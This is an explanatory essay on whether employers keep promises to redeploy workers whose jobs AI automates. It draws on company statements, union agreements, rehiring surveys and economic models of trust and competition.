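# Do companies keep their promises to redeploy workers displaced by automation?

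## What a redeployment promise says and what keeping it would mean

A redeployment promise is an employer's public statement that it will move staff whose work it automates to other jobs in the company, retrain them where needed, and not lay them off. Such promises predate the current wave of artificial intelligence. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health-care organisation, agreed to such terms with its unions in the late 1990s. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) describes them as especially helpful when Kaiser later invested heavily in electronic medical records. Executives in banking, retail and software have since made similar statements about AI, some firmer than others.

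Companies make these promises while other employers openly cite AI as a reason for cutting staff. By August 2026, American employers had attributed nearly 113,000 of that year's announced job cuts to AI, about 24% of the total, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026), which reported that count, also found that executives were choosing their words more carefully than before. Investors want proof that spending on AI pays off, and employees do not want to hear that their managers are thinking of replacing them.

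Whether anyone can rely on a redeployment promise depends on how often firms redeploy the people whose jobs they automate, and on whether making a promise causes a firm to redeploy more people than it otherwise would. Almost no study records which firms made a promise, so most of the evidence is only about how often redeployment happens.

### What can happen to a person whose job goes

Redeployment means moving an employee whose job is disappearing into a different job with the same employer. In a layoff, the employer ends the employment because it no longer needs the work, and the employee has no choice. Attrition is the fall in staff when people quit or retire and the employer does not replace them. Voluntary severance lies between attrition and layoff. The employer offers money to anyone willing to leave, and the employee decides, though often knowing that layoffs may follow if too few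 accept.

Retraining, which teaches a worker the skills for a different job, can precede any of these outcomes, so it is not redeployment by itself. Help in finding work elsewhere doesn't count as redeployment either, however generous it is. When Nokia cut its smartphone operations in 2011, affecting 5,900 workers, it gave them seed capital, training and counselling to help them find another employer or start a business. The Aspen Institute (2019) cites a follow-up three years later in which 57% of respondents had found jobs again and 9% were working as entrepreneurs, but Nokia had not kept these people.

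A displaced worker is someone who loses an established job because the employer no longer needs a person to do the work, or because the workplace shrinks or closes. American officials count these workers every two years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) reports 7.4 million for 2023 to 2025, of whom 3.3 million had held the job for at least three years. Of those 3.3 million, 44.4% lost the job because the employer abolished their position or shift. This category is the closest to automation, but it also includes ordinary reorganisations. Company documents often use "displaced" more loosely, for an employee whose position has gone but who is still on the payroll.

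Official turnover figures are little help in measuring how common redeployment is. Under the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Data Definitions*, its monthly survey of employers does not count transfers within the same workplace, and it counts a transfer to another site of the same company as a separation at the old site and a hire at the new one. The survey also puts layoffs in the same category as dismissals for misconduct. Outsiders therefore have to depend on the company's own account or on records that follow individual workers.

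### From forecast to contract

A forecast is the weakest kind of statement, because it can turn out wrong without anybody having broken their word. On 20 May 2026 Meta laid off 10% of its workforce and transferred 7,000 other employees to AI projects. The same day its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told staff in a memo that "we do not expect other company-wide layoffs this year" (Reuters, *Meta CEO tells employees he does not expect more company-wide layoffs*, 2026). His forecast covered about seven months, and "company-wide" did not rule out cuts in a single division.

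Plans for total headcount are also forecasts. *Walmart CEO wants 'everybody to make it to the other side'* (Paoli, 2025) reports that Walmart intends to keep about 2.1 million workers for three years while the mix of jobs changes. Doug McMillon, then its chief executive, called the chance for everyone to come through the change "our goal". A steady total doesn't protect any particular worker, because a retailer could lay off a thousand cashiers, hire a thousand technicians and still keep its headcount flat.

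A training target commits an employer to teaching workers but doesn't guarantee them a job afterwards. SightsIn Plus' *Infosys Will Redeploy Staff as AI Tools Boost Coding Speed* (2026) reported that Infosys, an Indian IT-services company, ruled out workforce reductions in June 2026 and pointed to the more than 275,000 employees it had trained in AI and related tools. That figure doesn't show how many jobs the training saved. According to the Aspen Institute, Ginni Rometty made this distinction explicitly when she ran IBM, arguing that employers should keep their workers employable even if they could not always guarantee them employment at the company.

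Large employers have also funded and publicly supported training that is not tied to any one company. RAISE US, a nonprofit founded by two former state governors, started in June 2026 with more than $500 million for education and training. Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and UPS are among the companies involved. Its aim is to help workers pivot to new careers (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*), which may well be with a different employer.

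An offer of other jobs goes further, because it concerns the affected people themselves. HR Grapevine's *JPMorgan has 'huge redeployment plans' for staff impacted by AI* quotes Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan as saying of staff displaced by AI at the bank that "we offer them other jobs". How much such an offer helps them still depends on how many people get one, where the new job is, what it pays and what happens to someone who turns it down.

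Another kind of promise is the no-layoff guarantee. In May 2023, Nithin Kamath, who leads the Indian online brokerage Zerodha, wrote that "we will not fire anyone on the team just because" a new piece of technology has made a job redundant (full text in Mollman, 2023, *CEO vows not to 'fire anyone because of A.I.'*). The words "just because" are a problem because the employer decides what reason to give for a dismissal, and job cuts seldom have only one. Etsy's chief executive said in August 2026 that 220 job cuts "weren't driven by AI" while acknowledging that AI was changing the skills the company needed, and Microsoft's head of personnel drew a similar distinction over 4,800 eliminated roles, Axios reported. Both statements may be accurate, but an employee with a guarantee like Zerodha's would have no easy way to check.

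All of these commitments are voluntary, so no contract, regulator or court can enforce them. A term in a union contract can be binding, which lets workers, a union, a regulator or a court enforce it. The best-documented example is Kaiser's. The *Employment and Income Security Agreement* (1999) of the Labor Management Partnership, the joint body of Kaiser and its unions, reads: "Our commitment is to re-deploy, not lay-off, employees who are displaced." According to the Los Angeles Times' *HMO to Provide Far-Reaching Job Protections*, Kaiser had to keep a displaced employee on the payroll for a year if it could not find that person a new job, whereas most job-security pacts of the time let companies dismiss people at short notice with severance or early retirement.

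The agreement is still in use. Kaiser Permanente's *KP Proposal to ONFHP and HNHP* (2026), a bargaining offer made that March, would keep it in full force while the two sides renegotiate much of the rest of their partnership.

Even so, a contract term can contain exceptions that weaken it. Kaiser's has one for "extraordinary circumstances", and the examples include technological changes that affect job classifications, which a worker might want protection from. The exception sends the matter to a joint senior-level review rather than cancelling the commitment, but Kaiser's leadership decides when circumstances qualify.

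Other contracts promise more or less than this. AT&T's *Southwest Bargaining Update* (2025) describes a commitment that qualifying employees "will be offered a job in the event of a surplus". The Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause* (October 2026) reports that seven unionised workers at Solid State Books in Washington ratified a clause allowing AI to enhance their work but not to replace or displace human labour. The Aspen Institute's description of Marriott's deal with its hotel workers includes 165 days' notice of automation and training for anyone whose hours fell, but no guarantee of a job.

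### A test of a kept promise

Because the wordings differ so much, "did the company keep its promise?" has no answer until someone fixes what to look for. Six questions cover most of it:

1. Whom does the promise cover?
2. How long does it last?
3. What share of the people whose jobs go receive an offer of another job, and what share take it?
4. What does the new job pay compared with the old one?
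5. How many of those people still work for the employer some years later?
6. What would have happened if the employer had promised nothing?

Kaiser's agreement specifies its terms in detail. A new job counts as comparable if the weekly hours, job classification, rate of pay and shift are close to the old ones and the workplace is within a reasonable distance. An employee who has to take a lower-paid position keeps the old rate of pay for at least a year and gets priority, where possible, for vacancies in the old classification. After that, the new position's wage scale normally applies, so a worker could be redeployed in line with the agreement and still end up earning less.

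Offers and acceptances need separate counts because an employer can offer jobs that few people are able to take, such as a night shift for a parent or a post two hundred miles away. The figures also need to show whether workers are still employed several years later. If a company counts only the move, someone who joins a new team in January and loses that job in November will appear as a success in that year's redeployment figures.

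### An invented example: 400 jobs in a call centre

Suppose a firm has 1,000 call-centre staff and installs software that removes 400 of the jobs. The firm and the numbers are invented. Over the next year the reduction happens like this:

| What happened | People | Share of the 1,000 staff | Share of the 400 removed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and the firm did not replace them (attrition) | 150 | 15% | 37.5% |
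| Moved to another job in the firm (redeployment) | 100 | 10% | 25% |
| Took voluntary severance | 80 | 8% | 20% |
| Lost their jobs in a layoff | 70 | 7% | 17.5% |

The firm can truthfully report "7% laid off" and add that most of the reduction came from people who left by choice. Yet only a quarter of the removed jobs ended in redeployment. The two figures differ so widely because the first is a share of everyone in the call centre and the second is a share of the jobs removed. The 150 people who left by choice did not need placing. Of the other 250, the firm redeployed 40%. That is arguably the fairest measure of how it treated the staff it had to deal with, provided the 150 did not quit because they expected to lose their jobs.

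Whether the firm kept its promise depends on what it promised. If its chief executive only forecast no company-wide layoffs, 70 layoffs in one call centre would not contradict the forecast. If the firm set a target to retrain all 400 people, it could have met the target before the layoffs began. If it promised to offer them other jobs, it kept that promise only if the 70 people it laid off had received offers and declined them, which the table cannot show. If it guaranteed no layoffs, it broke the guarantee to all 70. The layoffs would also have broken a guarantee in a union contract, but the 70 would have had somewhere to take a complaint.

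None of this shows whether the promise had any effect. If an otherwise identical firm that made no promise redeployed 90 people and laid off 80, the promise would account for 10 of the first firm's 100 moves, and the other 90 would have happened anyway.

### Measuring what a worker loses

Pay figures also don't show what would have happened without the displacement. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that in January 2026, about 49% of long-serving displaced workers who had lost a full-time job and found another were earning at least as much as before, down from 62% two years earlier. That comparison with past pay leaves out the third of long-serving displaced workers who had no job at the time of the survey, and it doesn't account for the raises the others would have received in their old jobs.

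An event study deals with both gaps. Researchers compare workers who lost their jobs at a known date with people of similar age, pay, industry and length of service whose employers did not lay them off. They follow both groups for several years before and after that date, usually in tax or social-security records, and can count a year without work as zero earnings. The loss in a given year is the change in the comparison group's average earnings since before the event, minus the change in the displaced group's.

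In an invented example, both groups earned an average of $40,000 in the year before the layoff. Three years after it, the displaced workers averaged $37,000 and the comparison group $44,000. A before-and-after comparison gives a loss of $3,000. The event study adds the $4,000 that the comparison group gained, for a loss of $7,000, or about 16% of what the displaced workers would have been earning without the layoff.

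The result depends on a good comparison group. If an employer lays off its weakest performers, their pay might have lagged anyway, and researchers will wrongly attribute some of that lag to the job loss. To check for this, they test whether the two groups' earnings moved in parallel in the years before the event. They also prefer to study closures and mass layoffs, where the employer has less choice over who goes. The same method works for automation. Researchers treat the year a firm automates as the event and follow everyone who was already employed there, whether or not they stayed.

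Measuring the effect of a promise would take a further comparison, between automating firms that made one and similar firms that did not. The selection problem is worse in this comparison, because the firms most willing to promise are probably those that expect to grow and be short of staff, and they would have redeployed many people anyway.

### Four views of the promise

Optimists think firms will redeploy workers because it is profitable, since an experienced employee with new skills can be worth more than a new hire and, as Infosys's leaders argue, the gains from AI can fund expansion. Sceptics expect competition to make firms break the promise. Kamath, who made a guarantee himself, predicted that many companies would let employees go, blame AI and make their shareholders richer. A third camp thinks the promise works if it is binding, and the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening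 collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* supports this view by citing protections against displacement that unions have already won. Others want public policy to protect workers whatever their employer promises, for example through the retraining and counselling that the Aspen Institute wants governments to provide before layoffs.

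## The case that firms will redeploy because it pays

Optimists expect employers to keep redeployment promises out of self-interest, though some of these optimists think many employers misjudge what is in their interest. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab, says that employers who measure AI's success in eliminated jobs have "a very narrow understanding" of what it can do. He made the remark in a New York Times report of 29 May 2026, which the Miami Herald reprinted as *AI doesn't have to mean layoffs*. Angelo (2026), in *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think*, quotes Helen Poitevin, an analyst at the research and advisory firm Gartner, as saying of layoffs, "That's not where the value is."

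### What a layoff costs the employer

An employer that lays people off pays severance, and if it has other jobs to fill, it also pays to recruit and train new workers. Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) cites an estimate from Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, that firms spend $1.27 for every dollar they save through layoffs. If that were true of layoffs in general, few would make financial sense, so the estimate must depend heavily on which costs Orgvue counts and over what period. LHH (2026), which sells outplacement services, reports that 73% of respondents think firing and rehiring costs more than redeployment, but that many employers still use layoffs as a regular planning tool.

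Experienced staff also know things that nobody has written down, such as which customers need careful handling or which part tends to fail. In July 2026, the staffing firm Robert Half, which earns money when employers hire, surveyed American hiring managers. Among those whose organisations had cut positions because of AI, 32% later had to reinstate the same or similar roles (Hong 2026, *‘AI rebounding’*). Of that group, 40% said the role needed institutional knowledge or context that AI could not replace, and 39% pointed to increased business demand, which is unrelated to any failing of the AI.

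This kind of knowledge is most valuable in the worker's old job or one close to it. An insurance clerk who moves to the company's sales team still knows the products and the people, but the firm no longer benefits from much of what she knows about processing claims. Experience is therefore a stronger reason for firms not to automate a job too quickly than to find the worker a different one.

Employers also need their staff's help to introduce the technology. Staff have to explain exceptions, notice errors and show colleagues how to use the new system, and they have little reason to do so if they expect to lose their jobs to it. Kochan and colleagues made this point about Kaiser, whose employment guarantee helped it introduce electronic medical records. Most employers can't count on that help. Angelo reports that a Great Place to Work survey of nearly 4,000 workers in 25 countries found that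 only 15% of employees at typical workplaces were enthusiastic about change and another 35% were open to it.

### The value of being believed

A firm that breaks a redeployment promise may find that nobody believes its next one. Economists analyse this kind of restraint with the theory of relational contracts, which are informal agreements that no court enforces and that last because both sides gain from continuing them. George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy are among the theory's main authors. In its simplest form, a firm keeps its word as long as

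G ≤ V / r

Here G is the one-off gain from breaking the promise, V is the yearly value of the cooperation the firm would lose, and r is the discount rate, or how much less the firm values money a year from now than money today. V/r is today's value of receiving V every year forever, starting next year. The condition assumes that workers notice the breach and never trust the firm again.

Suppose this time that the invented call centre from earlier promised another job to all 250 people who still needed a place after attrition, and that it has suitable vacancies for 150. Moving one person into a vacancy costs $15,000 in training and slow early work. Laying that person off and hiring an outsider costs $30,000, half in severance and half in recruitment and training. The firm saves $15,000 on each person it redeploys, so it would fill the 150 vacancies this way even if it had never promised anything.

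The promise matters for the other 100. Keeping one of them on the payroll until a job opens up costs $60,000, against $15,000 in severance, so breaking the promise saves $45,000 per worker, or $4.5 million in total. But suppose trust is worth $1,000 a year for each of the 600 people still working in the call centre, because fewer of them quit and more help with the next piece of software. That comes to $600,000 a year, which is worth $6 million today at a discount rate of 10%. This is more than the $4.5 million saved by breaking the promise, so the firm keeps it.

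Fairly small changes reverse the result:

| Change to the example | Gain from breaking the promise | Value of future cooperation | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.5 million | $6.0 million | Keeps it |
| Discount rate of 15% | $4.5 million | $4.0 million | Breaks it |
| No vacancy for 150 people instead of 100 | $6.75 million | $6.0 million | Breaks it |
| Firm needs workers' cooperation for only ten more years | $4.5 million | $3.7 million | Breaks it |
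| Even chance that nobody notices the breach | $4.5 million | $3.0 million | Breaks it |
| No vacancy for 150 people, but severance of $35,000 each | $3.75 million | $6.0 million | Keeps it |

The financial case for redeployment is weaker in a recession. Vacancies disappear across the whole firm at once, so the firm gains more by breaking its promise just when workers most need it to keep it. A firm short of cash will also care less about benefits that arrive years later.

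The value of trust to an employer is hard to measure, but workers seem willing to give up some pay for security. In a survey for INTOO, an outplacement company, 52% of employees said they would take a pay cut for job protection, according to the accountants' society NYSSCPA. An employer with a long record of avoiding layoffs has more to lose by cutting jobs than one without such a record. The syrup maker Torani, for example, has gone 103 years without a layoff, according to Stan (2026) in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*.

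Older research suggests that many firms can withstand a damaged reputation. In 1994 Sandra Robinson and Denise Rousseau published a survey of 128 management graduates, questioned at recruitment and again two years later. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026), 54.8% said their employer had violated the unwritten obligations they believed it had accepted. These graduates trusted their employer less and were more inclined to leave. But if more than half of employers break some such obligation within two years and still manage to recruit, the penalty for doing so can't be ruinous.

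### What employers found after cutting staff

In the best-documented of the 2026 surveys, Gartner (2026) questioned 350 executives in the third quarter of 2025. Their companies had annual revenue of at least $1 billion and were piloting or using AI agents, intelligent automation or similar tools. About 80% of the companies reported workforce reductions, and the rate was nearly the same among those with higher returns on the technology as among those with modest or negative returns.

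Gartner found that companies with higher returns from automation had cut staff about as often as those with lower returns. This counts against both the view that layoffs are the way to profit from automation and the view that they ruin the returns. Gartner counted "workforce reductions", which may include attrition as well as layoffs. It concludes that companies do better by making people more productive, which it calls amplification, but this concerns how they use the staff they keep. Gartner has no figure for how many people moved to other jobs.

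Another research firm, Forrester, reports that 55% of employers regret laying people off because of AI and expects companies to quietly reverse half of these layoffs, according to Stan. An executive can regret a layoff because of bad publicity or the loss of a few key people, so the 55% figure doesn't measure how many employers lost money. Forrester also expects the jobs to come back offshore or at significantly lower pay. By contrast, Gartner (2026) predicted in September that by 2029 employers will need to rehire 30% of the employees they laid off to replace with AI, often at significantly higher cost. The disagreement matters to the optimists' case because, if Forrester is right, an employer could cut jobs too early, reverse the decision and still save money overall.

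Employers that reinstate a role also don't necessarily bring back the person who held it. Careerminds, which sells outplacement services, polled 600 human-resources professionals in February 2026, all of whom had made layoffs in the previous year. Human Resources Director's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts* reports that 35.6% of the organisations with AI-led layoffs had already rehired for more than half of the roles they cut. Yet when the workforce-data company Visier analysed 2.4 million employees at 142 companies, it found that only about 5.3% of laid-off workers had returned, according to Digital Watch's *Companies call back workers as AI fails to replace jobs*. Visier's figure covers layoffs in general, so the two are not strictly comparable, but I expect some of the gap comes from employers hiring new people into the old roles. Similarly, Gartner (2026)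 predicted in February that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed staff cuts to AI would rehire for similar work under different job titles.

SHL, which sells talent-assessment tools, surveyed 1,029 employed adults in the United States and 1,007 in Britain in June and July 2026. SmarterArticles reports that 19% of the American respondents and 13% of the British respondents said that AI had replaced them and that the same employer had later asked them back.

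The American figure is not a credible estimate of how often this happens. Nineteen per cent of American workers would be about 30 million people, roughly four times the 7.4 million whom the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted as displaced for any reason from 2023 to 2025. Many respondents probably read the question loosely. The text of Hong's article gives the figure as a share of all American respondents, but the headline presents it as a share of workers replaced by AI, who would be a far smaller group.

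SHL's questions about the terms of a return are more useful. Fifty-one per cent of workers replaced by AI wanted a substantial pay rise before going back, 42% wanted guarantees of job security and 40% wanted to know how the employer would use AI in their role. Only 8% said they would refuse under any circumstances. Most of these people had probably never received a redeployment promise, but their answers bear on the relational-contract condition, which assumes that workers withdraw their cooperation for good. If most of them would cooperate again on better terms, a firm loses less by breaking its promise than the condition implies.

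### Veteran engineers at Ford

Ford's experience is better evidence for the value of unwritten knowledge. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* that over three years the carmaker hired 350 veteran engineers to train junior staff and reprogram AI tools that were not working well. Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had paid too little attention to the experience of its most knowledgeable engineers. In *The Work AI Handed Back*, Illingworth (2026) quotes him admitting that "mistakenly we thought" introducing AI and giving it the design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality product.

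The engineers now run mandatory weekly design reviews to find likely failures before a part reaches the factory. Within a year, Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's initial quality survey. Ford still uses AI and also credits it for the improvement. Its AI inspection system has more than 1,000 cameras across 33 plants.

Accounts of the hiring differ. Illingworth writes that Ford let its veteran engineers go and put 350 of them back on quality work in June 2026. Hong also gives the date as June but includes promotions in the total. In Rogelberg's more detailed account, some of the 350 came from suppliers and the rest were former Ford employees. Ford could not have redeployed engineers who had never worked for it, and nobody has published how many of the others lost their jobs to automation. The case supports the claim that experienced people are valuable, but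 it cannot show that Ford redeploys the people it displaces.

### Productivity without layoffs at Schneider Electric

Schneider Electric, a French energy-technology group with nearly 160,000 employees, chose a different course from the start, according to the New York Times report. In its call centres, AI searches millions of pages for an answer, which the agent then checks and adapts for the customer. At its factory in Le Vaudreuil, in Normandy, AI shows operators when they have washed enough sodium out of the silver paste used in electrical switches. This cut waste from the process by 73% in one year, and also saved water and laboratory fees. Schneider could make all these savings without dismissing anyone.

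The gains in call centres are more ambiguous. Brynjolfsson, Lindsey Raymond and Danielle Li studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a large American company and found that AI assistance helped them resolve 15% more problems on average. If the number of problems stays the same, about 870 agents can do the work of 1,000. Whether the other 130 keep their jobs depends on whether the employer has more customers to serve or different work to offer, as IKEA did when it retrained call-centre staff as design advisers. Some German employers have also retrained staff for new tasks when their technology changed. The Decoder points out that Brynjolfsson has a business interest in the subject because he co-founded a company that helps firms introduce AI.

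Schneider is also a poor test of what employers do when free to choose. Strict labour laws in some European countries make layoffs difficult and expensive, which has the same effect as the higher severance in the last row of the table. On 22 May 2026, a week before the New York Times report, Schneider's management and unions signed an agreement that creates committees on AI and runs until 2028, according to industriAll Europe's *Schneider pioneers social dialogue for AI and the green transition* (2026). The New York Times report also gives no headcount from before and after the company introduced AI, so readers can't tell how many jobs disappeared through attrition.

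### If the technology catches up

Most of the evidence that layoffs backfire comes from employers that cut staff before AI could do the work. In Canadian HR Reporter's *Are you sure you should be cutting those roles?* (2026), Nita Chhinzer, who studies management at the University of Guelph, describes these layoffs as "proactive cuts where the financial savings hadn't happened yet". Gartner's Caitlyn McDonough similarly complains in *AI rebounding will cost more* (Tilo, 2026) that employers decide how many people to let go before they understand what the work requires. She recommends forecasting the work first and dividing it between people and AI. An employer could follow that advice and still lay off just as many people, but later and with fewer mistakes.

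Regret over a premature layoff shows that the technology fell short at the time. The executives Gartner surveyed answered in the third quarter of 2025, and AI systems have become much more capable since then. As they improve, firms need fewer people to catch their errors, and some of the knowledge that made veterans hard to replace loses its value. The reputation argument also weakens, because a firm that expects to automate most of its remaining jobs will need its workers' trust for fewer years. This is why a ten-year horizon in the table was enough for the firm to break its promise.

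Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, has spent more than 15 years studying how to develop AI to help workers. Before joining the economics research team at the AI company Anthropic's research institute, he told the New York Times that he had become more doubtful that society could steer AI, and that at some point it would be "so much more productive and cheaper than humans".

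Employers as a group have not become more reluctant to cut jobs. Hong reports that they cited AI for 121,401 announced US job cuts from January to October 2026, more than double the 54,836 for all of 2025. But part of the rise may come from companies using AI for the first time, and some companies that cut jobs early may well have learned to be more careful.

Part of the optimists' case would still hold if AI improved. Severance would still cost money, and a growing firm would still save by moving someone it knows into a vacancy instead of hiring a stranger, provided that AI had not taken the vacancy too. For these reasons, the firm in the call-centre example would keep 150 people whether or not it had promised anything. It would keep the other 100 only while it valued their colleagues' trust enough.

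## The case that competition and weak enforcement undo the promise

Sceptics can expect redeployment promises to fail even if they accept that trust is worth money to an employer. Nobody can enforce a voluntary commitment, so it lasts only as long as the people in charge want to keep it. Those people may leave, or they may come under pressure to break it when rivals lower their costs by cutting staff.

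### New owners and managers

Shleifer and Summers (1988), in *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers*, studied what happens to a company's promises when a buyer acquires it against its managers' wishes. They start with implicit contracts, a firm's unwritten understandings with its workers. An employee spends years learning skills useful at only one firm because she trusts it to reward her later. Shareholders benefit from that effort, so they appoint managers whom workers can trust, often people who have spent 20 or 30 years at the company.

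Later, keeping the understanding may cost shareholders more than breaking it. The trusted managers keep it anyway, but a buyer can remove them and has made no commitment to the workers. In one hypothetical example, the financier Carl Icahn buys a company and lays off thousands of senior employees who had been promised lifetime employment by the previous managers, and the share price rises by 25%.

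Small concessions to workers can greatly reduce a company's value, because wages are usually much larger than profits. Shleifer and Summers imagine a firm that pays 14 workers $5 a year each, spends $20 on materials and has sales of $100. It earns $10 a year and, at a 10% cost of capital, is worth $100. Overpaying the workers by 5% costs $3.50 a year and reduces the firm's value by 35%. By the same arithmetic, keeping one worker for whom the firm has no useful job would cost $5 a year, or half its profit. A buyer who ignores a redeployment promise could therefore pay well above the market price and still make money.

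Shleifer and Summers's main real-world example is Icahn's takeover of the airline TWA in 1985. They estimate that he paid a premium of $300 million to $400 million. Icahn cut the pay of pilots and machinists and replaced many flight attendants with lower-paid recruits. Shleifer and Summers value the workers' losses at about $600 million, after subtracting the value of the shares they received. This is good evidence that a buyer can profit at workers' expense, but weaker evidence about broken promises, because TWA's managers already had bad relations with the unions and most of the losses came from lower pay. The pilots also had a contract with Icahn that largely ruled out pilot layoffs, so they did not have to rely on his goodwill.

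Two economists raised objections in comments published with the chapter. Bengt Holmstrom was skeptical of the argument that a buyer has no reputation to lose because he "never made any promise". If shareholders can choose trustworthy managers, he wrote, they can also dismiss them when trust becomes expensive, without a takeover. Oliver Williamson thought that managers in industries with little competition give workers generous terms for the sake of a quiet life, and that new competitors threaten those terms. Neither objection should reassure an employee with a redeployment promise. If Holmstrom is right, existing shareholders can end it themselves, and if Williamson is right, it may last only until competition increases.

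Most large employers will change chief executives long before anyone tries to buy them. Doug McMillon has already left as Walmart's chief executive, partway through the three years in which the company plans to keep its headcount steady. His successor may well support the plan but is free to drop it.

### What happened after 181 chief executives signed a pledge

Some managers may never have meant to change anything. In August 2019, 181 chief executives, including those of JPMorgan, Walmart, IBM, AT&T and Amazon, signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, an association of the heads of large American companies. They committed to delivering value to employees, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. This was a voluntary public commitment to employees, though it did not promise redeployment.

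Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, collected more than 600 documents from the 128 American public companies that had joined, to find out whether the companies had made a real commitment or mainly wanted good publicity. Over the next two years, 105 of the companies updated their corporate governance guidelines, which set out whose interests the board should serve. Only nine changed the wording about the company's purpose, and 57 kept an explicit commitment to put shareholders first.

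Some shareholders then tried to hold companies to the statement by submitting 42 proposals at 26 of them, asking, for example, for a report on how the company would carry it out or for employees on the board. All 26 companies opposed the proposals. Seventeen said they already followed the statement's principles and were not planning any major changes. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had chaired the Roundtable when it issued the statement, but the bank's lawyers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the statement "does not subject the Company to any new commitments".

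Bebchuk and Tallarita conclude that the companies signed mostly for show. Their evidence, which comes from governance documents, is strong on what the companies thought they had agreed to, but it doesn't show how they treated workers. A company that already treated its staff well could truthfully say it had nothing to change.

Other researchers looked at conduct. *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values* (Dammann and Lawrence, 2024) found that signatories were slightly more likely than other public companies to leave Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Signatories also scored higher on a commercial index of commitment to employees when they signed. JUST Capital's *Here's How the Business Roundtable Stacks Up on Serving its Stakeholders* ranked 68 of 134 signatories in the top 200 of 922 companies. By contrast, *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal,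 2024) found no evidence that signatories put stakeholders first, either before or after they signed.

These studies differ mainly on what kind of company signed. Even the favourable results don't show that signing changed anything, because better employers may have been more willing to sign. The same doubt applies to redeployment promises, though a promise could still help workers identify better employers.

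Tyler Wry of the Wharton School tracked the signatories' behaviour. In an interview with Ryssdal, Hollenhorst and Palacios (2020), in *How are CEOs doing on their stakeholdlers pledge?*, he said that signatories did begin to change after August 2019, returning less money to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks. Then the pandemic hit, and they did no better than other companies in the S&P 500 index of large American firms. According to Penn Today, Wry found them more likely than other big companies to lay off staff in the first months of the pandemic. He did not think the crisis alone explained this, since other companies in the same industries faced the same shock and responded differently.

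The early change Wry found suggests that a public commitment can have some effect, but the layoffs suggest that it fails when keeping it becomes expensive. The Roundtable has continued to defend the statement. Its president, Joshua Bolten, said in 2021 that chief executives had "pledged" to run their companies for the benefit of all stakeholders (Business Roundtable, 2021). The Roundtable later wrote of how its members "aspire to run their companies", an aspiration that is much harder to break than a pledge.

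Shivaram Rajgopal, who co-wrote the more critical study of conduct, thinks customers are the best check on companies until someone can enforce such commitments. He cites the boycotts of Nike over child labour, according to Columbia Business School. But customers would need to know that a company had broken its promise, and a bank's customers are unlikely to find out whether it offered its former claims staff another job.

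### The advantage of cutting staff

A chief executive who intends to keep a redeployment promise still has to compete with firms that made none. In February 2026, the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) uses Block's layoffs to introduce a mathematical model of why firms might automate too much even by their own standards. Laid-off workers are also customers, and when they spend less, every firm in the market loses sales.

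The model has four main quantities:

- **s** is the cost saved per automated task. If a worker's wage is 1 and AI does the same task for 0.3, s is 0.7.
- **ℓ** is the demand lost per displaced worker. Suppose workers spend half their income on the sector's products, and a displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost income through a new job or benefits. Then ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7 × 1, or 0.35.
- **N** is the number of identical firms, here 10.
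- **k** is the friction, or how quickly tasks become harder to automate as a firm works through them. Here it is 1.

A firm automates until the next task costs as much in friction as it brings in. The firm keeps the whole saving, s, but the ten firms share the lost sales equally, so it bears only ℓ/N, or 0.035. It therefore automates this share of its tasks:

(s − ℓ/N) / k = (0.7 − 0.035) / 1 = 66.5%

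If the ten firms chose together, they would count all the lost sales:

(s − ℓ) / k = (0.7 − 0.35) / 1 = 35%

So the firms automate 31.5 percentage points more than would be best for them jointly, even without counting the workers' welfare. A monopolist would stop at 35% because it would bear all the lost sales. With a very large number of firms, each would automate 70%, twice the joint optimum.

The same numbers show why a firm does not limit automation on its own. The table gives the change in profit, measured in workers' wages, for a firm with 1,000 tasks, compared with no automation at any firm.

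| | Other nine firms automate 35% | Other nine firms automate 66.5% |
|---|---|---|
| This firm automates 35% | +61 | −38 |
| This firm automates 66.5% | +111 | +12 |

The firm earns about 50 more by automating 66.5%, whatever the others do. In this prisoner's dilemma, all ten firms reason the same way, and each earns 12 instead of the 61 they could all have earned.

Helping displaced workers recover more of their lost income narrows the gap, but the gap closes only when they recover all of it. If they recover 60% instead of 30%, ℓ falls to 0.2, the firms automate 68% of tasks, and the joint optimum rises to 50%, which leaves a gap of 18 points. The firms automate slightly more than before because each displaced worker now reduces their sales by less. The gap shrinks only because more automation has become worthwhile for the group.

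Cheaper AI alone would raise both figures equally and leave the gap unchanged. But Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that the gap widens if AI also produces more per task than a person does, because each firm then automates partly to take customers from the others. Since all of them do it, none gains market share.

### Why an agreement between firms would not hold

The ten firms could promise each other to stop automating at 35%, but the table shows that a firm that broke the agreement while the others kept it would raise its gain from 61 to 111. Talking doesn't help, because every firm may already understand the problem perfectly and still do better by automating more.

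Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give further reasons to expect an agreement between firms to fail. Firms cannot easily observe how much of their work rivals have automated, so they could not write a contract about it or quickly catch a firm that cheated. By the time they did, that firm would have spent the money and could not readily reverse the change. An agreement would also work fully only if every firm joined. If five of the ten firms joined and kept to it, they would automate 52.5% of their tasks, still well above 35%, while the other five would continue to automate 66.5%.

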